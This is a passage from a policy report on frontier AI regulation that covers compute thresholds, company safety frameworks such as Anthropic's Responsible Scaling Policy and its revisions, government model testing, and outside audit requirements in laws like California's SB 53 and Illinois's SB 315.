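| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | The Commission can also designate models |
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties |
| RAISE Act, final version | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |

A revenue test is practical because companies already calculate their revenue, whereas the cost of a training run depends on how they account for chips and electricity. As computing gets cheaper, more small developers and universities will be able to cross 10^26, and a revenue test exempts them from the heaviest duties. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with almost no sales could raise billions from investors and train one of the most capable models in the world.

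### The dispute over the line

Some critics rejected any compute threshold. ABC News reported that Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, asked on a podcast what would happen if 10^26 was the size of model needed to "cure cancer". Neither Biden's order nor any of the laws caps training, which is where this would be a serious objection. Developers above the threshold have to report, test or publish, but they can still train larger models. Some advocates do want a cap. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a limit of 10^27 operations in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised), and also proposed registering all training runs above 10^25. He described the order's reporting rule as a slightly weaker version of that registration.

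Other critics thought compute thresholds would miss dangerous models. Sara Hooker, who had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation* and was then head of the AI company Cohere's research nonprofit, argued in July 2024 that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) cited techniques such as sparse training, which skips part of the arithmetic, as a reason to doubt any count of operations. Kutterer observed that small models with more and better training data could already beat larger ones. Newsom warned in his veto message that SB 1047 could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

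These critics are right that more capable models will fall below a fixed threshold as better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less compute. Anderljung and colleagues made the same point when they first suggested 10^26. They proposed that a formula tied to new models' test results could lower the threshold, much as American law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation. Neither the EU nor the states adopted such a formula. Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker that efficiency improves gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust, and that a first filter doesn't have to measure risk precisely.

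It is harder to decide whether to count compute used after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that later improvements can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They still preferred not to count this work, because fine-tuning (further training on selected material) usually took only about 1% of the compute of the original run, and many different companies might do it to the same model. Their argument is weaker now, because developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Legislators had already chosen a wider count. A recital in the AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

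No law in the table counts the compute a finished model uses while working on an answer. That compute can also make a model much more capable, which is why Epoch AI would not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores.

The EU has the best answer to these objections because exceeding its threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose one. The Commission can also change the threshold. All three provisions were already in the November 2023 draft. California's law is less flexible. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

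Another option is to test for dangerous abilities instead of measuring compute. Trump's June 2026 order directed agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold from the results, according to the text that CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, published with comments. Such tests track the danger more closely than compute does, but a developer can't tell from its training plans whether a model will exceed a classified benchmark. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 proposal would regulate the largest developers as companies, regardless of the size of any one model. The revenue test in SB 53 partly follows this approach, but it applies only to companies that have crossed the compute line.

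A year after warning about a false sense of security, Newsom signed SB 53 with the same threshold of 10^26, which suggests that the number was not the main obstacle in California.

### What survived the revocation

When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, companies no longer had to report their training runs, security measures, test results or computing clusters under it, and the Commerce Department no longer had to keep the threshold up to date. Grok-3, the first model known to exceed the order's threshold, came out the following month. But the reporting duty had covered planned and ongoing training, so it should have applied to xAI well before the release.

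No federal reporting duty has replaced it. Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026) called the June 2026 order a notable departure for an administration that had favoured deregulation, but the order's arrangement for early access to models is voluntary.

The compute threshold remained in use after Trump revoked Biden's order because legislators had put it into texts he could not revoke. Biden's order used it to make companies tell the government about their training runs, often before a model existed, while SB 53 uses it mainly to make them tell the public about their safety practices and finished models. Publication lets more people check a company's promises, but a company will put less into a public document than it might tell an agency in confidence.

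The compute threshold's force is "binding and applied" in the EU and California, and "binding but not yet applied" in New York, where the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fidelity is high for the threshold itself, since the two states use the exact figure from the 2023 paper and the EU uses a stricter one. Fidelity is only partial for the early reporting to government that Anderljung and colleagues also wanted. The EU requires this reporting, but the two states have mostly replaced it with publication. Durability is nil for the federal duty and good for the threshold, which was still law in all three places in December 2026.

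## Company safety frameworks and their passage into law

In California, the main duty of a large developer above the compute threshold is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. No other proposal from 2023 has spread as widely. Twelve companies had published a framework by the end of 2025, and the EU and three US states have since included the idea in their rules. But the researchers who designed these frameworks wanted them to specify when a company must stop building more powerful models, and the state laws don't require that.

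### The if-then design

METR, then still called ARC Evals, explained the design in September 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defined such a policy by the level of AI capability that a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and by the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue. This became known as an if-then commitment. If tests find a dangerous ability and the company can't provide the matching safeguards in time, it stops until it can. METR wanted each policy to cover five things:

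- **Limits:** which test results would show that further scaling (making models more capable) was unsafe
- **Protections:** which current safeguards the company needs to contain catastrophic risks
- **Evaluation:** how the company will catch early warning signs
- **Response:** whether it is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and protections can't catch up quickly
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that the company is keeping its word, and how it will avoid rushed or hidden changes to the policy

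In METR's example, a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The developer must stop users from getting that help and secure the model's weights so that nobody can steal them and remove the restrictions. If it can't stop users from getting the help, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it can't secure the weights, it must protect them as well as possible and avoid developing further models with that ability until its security improves. For a model that could automate AI research, METR thought adequate protection might depend on scientific advances that nobody could schedule, so a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause.

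The design was meant to appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Those who expected a catastrophe would get a halt once tests found dangerous abilities, and those who thought the worry premature could carry on until then. This only works if the tests are good, and METR admitted that the science was very new and that tests might miss warning signs or constantly raise false alarms.

METR also expected people to object that careful companies would stop scaling while careless ones overtook them. It suggested an escape clause that would let a company keep scaling if its rivals posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough, and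 described the policies as a first step, not a substitute for regulation.

### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR, then called ARC Evals, published its explanation of such policies. Anthropic's announcement nevertheless credited ARC Evals with originating the idea, and the policy describes its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that ARC Evals and Paul Christiano were developing. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed that spring had also supported pausing development if a model proved dangerous enough.

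The policy set out AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. Level 3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

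A model can become dangerous between tests, so Anthropic built in a margin. It measured this in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power. The company would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and it designed the tests to give a warning once the model reached one-sixth of the dangerous level. Even if one test took place just before that point and found nothing, the next would take place just before the model reached two-thirds of the dangerous level.

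If a test gave a warning and the next level's security measures weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training and study the model. If the test turned out to be too cautious, Anthropic could resume training after writing a better test and updating the policy. If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic could not resume until the security measures were ready. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down access to the weights and its leaders would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

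Anthropic's first policy stated only one exception, an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not qualify. A footnote about measuring risk added that other companies' models posing a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy was stricter on this point than the escape clause METR suggested.

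Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own safety policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies. The essay *RSPs are pauses done right* argued that people campaigning for a general pause should support good policies of this kind as a concrete first step.

### Other companies and the Seoul promise

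OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated risks from low to critical in areas such as cybersecurity. It barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still rated "high" after safeguards, and from further developing one that still rated "critical". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, was looser. If safeguards proved insufficient, the company might pause release or development.

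Anthropic (2026) later credited its own policy with encouraging both companies. That may be true, but METR was consulting with several parties on the idea in 2023, so rivals could have learned of it without Anthropic.

The idea spread further at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to state what level of risk the company considered intolerable, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. If safeguards couldn't keep the risk below that level, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The promise included METR's stopping rule but let each company decide what counted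 as intolerable.

Four more companies signed later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It counted twelve companies with published frameworks that December, the same number METR had counted in March, the month after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu, Minimax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute as signatories without one. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices. Eight of the 20 signatories had therefore failed to publish the framework they had promised, which was the easiest part of the commitment to check.

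### From company policy to legal duty

The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers of the largest models to write a Safety and Security Framework. The Code is the official text closest to METR's design. A company that signs it agrees to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the company has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office can see them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on the Code.

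California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the official digest that CalMatters reproduces. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its model weights and who is responsible for carrying this out. The law is broader than Anthropic's first policy in one respect, because its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

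But SB 53 sets no point at which a company must pause. A company that promises in its framework to pause must keep that promise for as long as the framework includes it. The company can also leave the promise out, or remove it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The legislature's stated intent was "to create more transparency", with safety depending partly on developers taking due care (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

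Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reported. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027.

| Text | What a company must do if its safeguards fall short |
|---|---|
| METR's design, 2023 | Stop scaling, unless it openly invokes an escape clause |
| Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | Pause training or delay release |
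| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Not develop or deploy the model |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Not proceed unless it judges the risks acceptable |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315, 2025–2026 | Follow its own published framework |

These laws very probably descend from the company frameworks. Older law had long required other industries to write safety plans, but it would not have supplied the idea of thresholds for a model's dangerous abilities. Some of the same people were also involved. The California Legislature's analysis lists Encode and Economic Security California Action among SB 53's sponsors, and both groups had worked on SB 1047 under slightly different names. Anthropic and GovAI researchers say the principles behind the frameworks informed SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. Neither source is neutral, but the texts support their claim.

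The largest developers already had safety frameworks, which probably helped these laws pass. A law requiring them to publish and follow a framework would add little burden, whereas one specifying when they had to stop could have been very burdensome.

### Anthropic drops the commitment to pause

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called itself "a public commitment" and ruled out training or releasing any model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

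Anthropic's main reason was that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. METR's escape clause was supposed to solve this problem.

Anthropic also said that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had added the level 3 safeguards as a precaution, but it could hardly persuade governments or rivals to act on evidence that it found inconclusive itself.

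Finally, no single company could provide some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible", and said it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to help by this stage, but US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

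Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to pause or to pay for very expensive safeguards.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the level 3 safeguards, which the company activated in May 2025, but moves protection against theft by states into the recommendations for the industry. It adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. It also adds Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it.

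### Was it a broken promise?

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, or of having made its commitment sound more binding than it was. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a detailed analysis by GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, describes their first reaction as "rather negative". They thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because doing so would be less embarrassing. They also worried that other companies would weaken their frameworks without adding anything in return.

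They became more positive after weighing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment, paused, and fallen behind. It could also have kept the commitment and used its escape clause when the time came, but that would have tempted it to play down the risk. They preferred that it drop the commitment and explain why. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of safety staffing, and that by its own logic it should be pushing harder for regulation.

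Williams and Freund were less troubled than others, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and partly because the commitment had always been conditional. The second point is much stronger for later versions of the policy than for the first. They note that the 2023 policy had only the narrow exception for an extreme emergency. Version 2.0, in October 2024, also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

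So the critics are right about what Anthropic originally promised. In its defence, the company did not break the promise by releasing a model. It changed the policy openly, and the first version had allowed for changes with board approval, although Anthropic expected most of them to be incremental. But the promise was supposed to matter when stopping became expensive, and Anthropic withdrew the promise when it saw that point approaching, so outsiders can't rely on this kind of commitment.

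### What the later versions say

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. Version 3.1 clarified that the company is free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. As of 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as the latest.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as version 3.4 is titled, does commit the company to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research:

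- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed until it can or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then match their overall safety, and delay until it does.

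The company acknowledges in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither situation applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor.

Part of METR's escape clause has also survived. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies going ahead partly by what its rivals are doing, it must use its Risk Report to explain the comparison with rivals and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

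On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to the filing, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes. METR had given automated AI research as a case that might call for an indefinite pause. Under version 3.4 of the policy, meeting the threshold calls for ambitious security research, detailed monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development, closer study of its models' behaviour and outside review of its Risk Reports, but does not require the company to stop.

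The old policy might not have stopped it either. Its thresholds applied to what a model could do, and Anthropic did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the relevant threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

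### Did companies keep their commitments?

The best-known study of compliance covers earlier, vaguer promises that companies began making to the White House in July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

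The study measured disclosure, so a zero doesn't prove that a company's security was bad. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. But a promise that nobody outside the company can check gives the public little assurance, even if the company is keeping it.

Most evidence about the frameworks comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several shortfalls. It had completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk. It also changed the rules, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and replacing the fixed margin with a more general requirement. These changes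 may have been sensible, but they show how easily a company can change a voluntary rule to match its practice.

The frameworks did change what Anthropic did. The company says it developed better filters for dangerous requests to meet its own level 3 standard, which it put into effect while still unsure whether its models required it. Under its newer Roadmap, it also completed a goal on finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical safeguards almost three months early, according to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, though it set the goal and judged the result itself. So there is some evidence that companies will add safeguards because a framework calls for them, but no comparable evidence that they will pause, since Anthropic never announced a pause under its old rule.

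The duty to have a safety framework gets the highest grade for force, "binding and applied", in the EU and California. In New York and Illinois it is graded "binding but not yet applied". Fidelity is partial because the laws kept the written thresholds, the safeguards and some of the accountability that METR wanted, but only the EU Code kept a version of the stopping rule, and it lets the company judge when the rule applies. Durability is good for the duty to publish, which still stood everywhere in December 2026, but poor for the commitment to pause, which the first company to make it withdrew after 29 months.

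## Evaluations, government testing and outside audits

A safety framework relies on tests to show when a model has become dangerous, and the developer usually both runs the tests and interprets the results. AI safety researchers have proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities, that governments test them too, and that independent bodies audit the developers. Adoption of these proposals has varied widely. By December 2026, the EU legally required developers to evaluate their largest models, US government testers still needed companies' consent, and only Illinois had made outside audits compulsory, starting in 2028.

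Expert support can't explain the difference, because the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed backed outside audits just as strongly as dangerous-capability evaluations.

### Testing by developers

Shevlane and colleagues made an early case for dangerous-capability evaluations in 2023, and legislators have since taken up the idea with little resistance. CSIS compared nine texts, including six state bills, the EU Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments, and found some form of risk assessment in all of them. The largest companies had little reason to object, because they were already running such tests. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting SB 53 that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many of its rivals already followed. The letter appears in an analysis written for the state Assembly (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025).

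The laws differ in how much testing they require. The EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate their largest models but lets them choose internal or external testers. According to the Assembly's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. A company whose framework promises few tests can therefore comply by running only those. With each new model, a large developer under SB 53 must publish a report that describes its risk assessments and whether the model reached any of the company's own risk thresholds.

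California and Illinois also call for confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the danger from models a company uses internally. This goes a small way toward the proposal by Shevlane and colleagues that test results should influence a model's training as well as its release.

Companies' testing has been uneven. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale harms such as bioterrorism. Companies do sometimes publish alarming results. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, reported that Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, told Illinois senators that three leading companies had said their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. But outsiders still don't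 know how hard a company looked, so when a test finds nothing, they can't easily tell whether the test was weak or strong.

Testing by developers is rated "binding and applied" for force in the EU. In California, only the duty to explain and report is binding. Fidelity is high in the EU but partial in California, where companies choose their own tests and the law doesn't require them to act on bad results. Durability is good because no government that adopted the duty had withdrawn it by December 2026.

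### Testing by governments

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Otherwise officials would have to rely on what companies chose to tell them. They mainly proposed measuring the field as a whole. Testing a company's unreleased model is more intrusive, but it requires the same staff and skills.

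Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that mostly does measurement and has little to do with enforcement. Neither institute could require a company to hand over a model. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to their models.

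Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. CSIS treats the new names as part of a wider move away from the language of safety, and notes that the names of the international summits went from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact" over the same period.

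The American institute survived Trump's revocation of Biden's order and took on more work. By June 2026, five companies let it test models before public release, up from two. CSIS's list of the five doesn't include Meta or any Chinese developer.

Government testing probably survived because Biden's officials could present it as safety policy and Trump's could present it as national security. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticized "red tape" but still called for the government to be "at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models". Testing also commits a government to very little, because officials don't have to act if they learn that a model is dangerous.

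In spring 2026, the White House considered going further. Just after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a possible order to ensure that future models with serious security implications were "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Such an order would have come close to requiring approval. But the order Trump issued in June left early access voluntary and gave the government no veto over releases.

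There is a reasonable case for keeping such testing voluntary, because companies may share more with testers who can't punish them, and a small agency needs developers' help to test an unfamiliar model well. But the developers that most need testing, those that are careless or have something to hide, also have the most reason to refuse it. The EU has addressed this by giving its AI Office the power to evaluate large models itself, for instance when a company's documents aren't enough to determine whether it is complying with the AI Act.

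Government testing is voluntary in the United States and Britain. It follows Whittlestone and Clark's proposal fairly closely, because both governments now have staff who measure frontier models directly. The match is weaker if the standard is testing that a company can't refuse. Government testing has been surprisingly durable for something that began as executive action, since the US institute outlasted the administration that created it.

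### The audit clause in the bills

An outside evaluator tests the model, while an outside auditor checks whether the developer did what it was supposed to do. Legislators have used the terms loosely, and the duty has differed from one text to the next.

| Text | Outside check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Duties for auditors as well as developers | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluation of models, with two exceptions | Published in 2025, voluntary to sign |
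| SB 53, California | Audits from 2030 | Clause removed in 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Mandatory outside check | Clause removed in 2025 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Annual audit from 2028 | Enacted in 2026 |
| HB 4668, Michigan | Mandatory outside check | Not close to approval in mid-2026 |
| S. 2630, Massachusetts | Disclosure of any outside check | Pending in mid-2026 |

The EU Code requires outside evaluation of the model itself. The AI Act doesn't, so companies complained that the Code went beyond the law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's working group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The requirement survived, but a company can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find adequate experts. The second exception could apply often, because qualified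 evaluators are scarce and a company that doesn't want one has little reason to search hard.

California's SB 53 began without an audit clause. The Assembly's privacy committee added one in July 2025 but delayed it until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Amendments on 5 September removed the clause, even though the expert group that Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 had recommended third-party evaluations three months earlier. The bill still required companies to disclose whether they had used outside evaluators.

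Nobody has publicly explained who wanted the clause removed. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He didn't mention audits. Anthropic's representative supported the amended bill at that hearing, and three trade groups (CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association) still opposed it unless it changed further. When a legislator asked why the large platforms hadn't taken a position, Senator Wiener said he couldn't speak for them.

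Accounts differ on how far New York's audit requirement got. CSIS says that it was in the initial version of the RAISE Act and met fierce opposition. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that the state passed an audit requirement, then quietly dropped it after months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. Both agree that the signed law doesn't contain it. As in California, a developer only has to disclose whether it used an outside assessor.

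### Why Illinois kept the audit

Sponsors announced Illinois's SB 315 on 13 May 2026. The Senate passed it 52–5 the following week, and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls Illinois the first state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models, but the duty is narrower than that description suggests.

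The Illinois General Assembly's enrolled *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Starting in 2028, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks, lists any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. That section also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could report those too.

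To keep the auditor independent, the Act bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the company may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

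Neither Illinois nor California requires anyone outside the company to test a model. In both states, the developer only has to describe how it uses outside assessors and report how far they were involved. The audit can't be stricter than the framework it checks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives the example of a company writing that it "may also solicit external expert input", which leaves an auditor with nothing to verify. If the company had promised to run a specific test before every release, an auditor could look for the results.

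The sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, justified the clause by saying, "We need to have outside reporting rather than reporting from within." Legislators in California and New York presumably understood that too, so something else must explain why the clause survived in Illinois.

Company support is the clearest difference. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315 with the audit in it. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that both companies had hired lobbyists in Springfield and taken part in private talks on the Senate's AI bills. In California, Anthropic supported the final SB 53, but OpenAI was not among those who spoke for it at the September hearing.

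The talks did lead Edly-Allen to drop a different requirement. An earlier bill she sponsored would also have made large companies write child-protection plans for their chatbots, but she gave it up for SB 315 after the negotiations produced what she called "recommendations and red lines". Anthropic had supported the stricter proposal, so the red lines probably came from someone else, and the audit requirement evidently didn't cross them.

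The companies had reasons to accept it. OpenAI said it wanted the states to create a de facto national approach while Congress failed to act. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic had argued that without legal duties, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety work. Audits make such cuts harder for rivals to hide. The maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is also small for firms of this size, at 0.2% of annual revenue even for a company with $500 million.

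Legislators also changed the clause to meet objections. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Senate, complained that nothing in the first version would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Amendments the following week set out who could do the work, what the report had to cover and how to protect company secrets, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Senate Republicans, the state emergency agency, Secure AI and Anthropic had asked for the amendments. But the later deadline can't be the main reason the clause survived, because California's clause would not have applied until 2030 and was still removed.

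The order in which the states acted probably helped. By May 2026, the largest developers already faced safety-framework laws in California and New York, so the audit was the main new requirement for them in Illinois. In California, the audit had been one of many requirements in a bill whose predecessor the governor had vetoed. Illinois senators also voted weeks after Anthropic held back Mythos. With one successful case, nobody can separate these influences with much confidence, but open support from the two best-known developers looks like the most important.

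Some industry groups opposed the bill, including TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of small AI companies, called the audit an expensive requirement for start-ups with few or no lawyers. This objection is weak because the duty begins at $500 million in revenue, though Kudon also argued that more companies would reach that figure as AI grew.

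The lack of standards is a more serious problem. Financial auditors have accounting rules to check against, while the Illinois law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" that people have barely begun to write for AI. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thinks that the wait until 2028 is long enough and that the law will create demand for auditors. That seems plausible for compliance checks, which mostly compare a company's records with its promises, but less plausible for judging whether a model is safe.

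The Act also lets a developer follow a federal rule instead, but only if that rule includes outside audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Congress could still override the Act altogether.

### Voluntary verification

Other states have tried a voluntary version. Fathom, a nonprofit funded by philanthropists, promotes what it calls independent verification organisations. The state sets safety goals and approves private verifiers, which work out how to test whether products meet them. If an AI company chooses to have its product verified and the product passes, the company gets a seal of approval and evidence it can use in its defence if somebody sues.

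Connecticut has gone furthest with a trial. Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, now Public Act 26-15, in spring 2026. The official summary from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes a pilot programme with up to five approved verifiers and a later evaluation by a university institute. According to the summary, the programme is meant to ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. Fathom says it is meant to check products against standards for reducing risk and preventing harm, which sounds much more like a safety test.

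Fathom counts Virginia as the first state to "advance" the model through legislation, which may overstate what the state did. An earlier version of the bill would have let verifiers apply for a licence, according to the summary in LegiList's *SB 384* (2026). The enacted text, Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), only requires a legislative commission to study whether such a scheme is feasible and to report by 1 November 2026. Its force is "none" on the scale used for the other measures, though a lenient reader could call it a step towards adoption.

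On 9 September 2026, a year after California dropped audits from SB 53, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating verification organisations. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and will bar anyone not on it from carrying out audits needed to comply with state law.

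Neither law requires frontier developers to commission an audit. But both begin to address the objection that nobody knows who is qualified to perform one, which might make it easier to pass an audit requirement later. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that a separate California regime could emerge before national and international standards were ready. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, still concluded that California would have to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI.

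Voluntary verification avoids most of the opposition that mandatory audits attract, but the developers most likely to fail can opt out. A company that chooses its own verifier also has reason to prefer a lenient one, especially if passing will help it in court. State approval of the verifiers reduces this second problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### The White House accord

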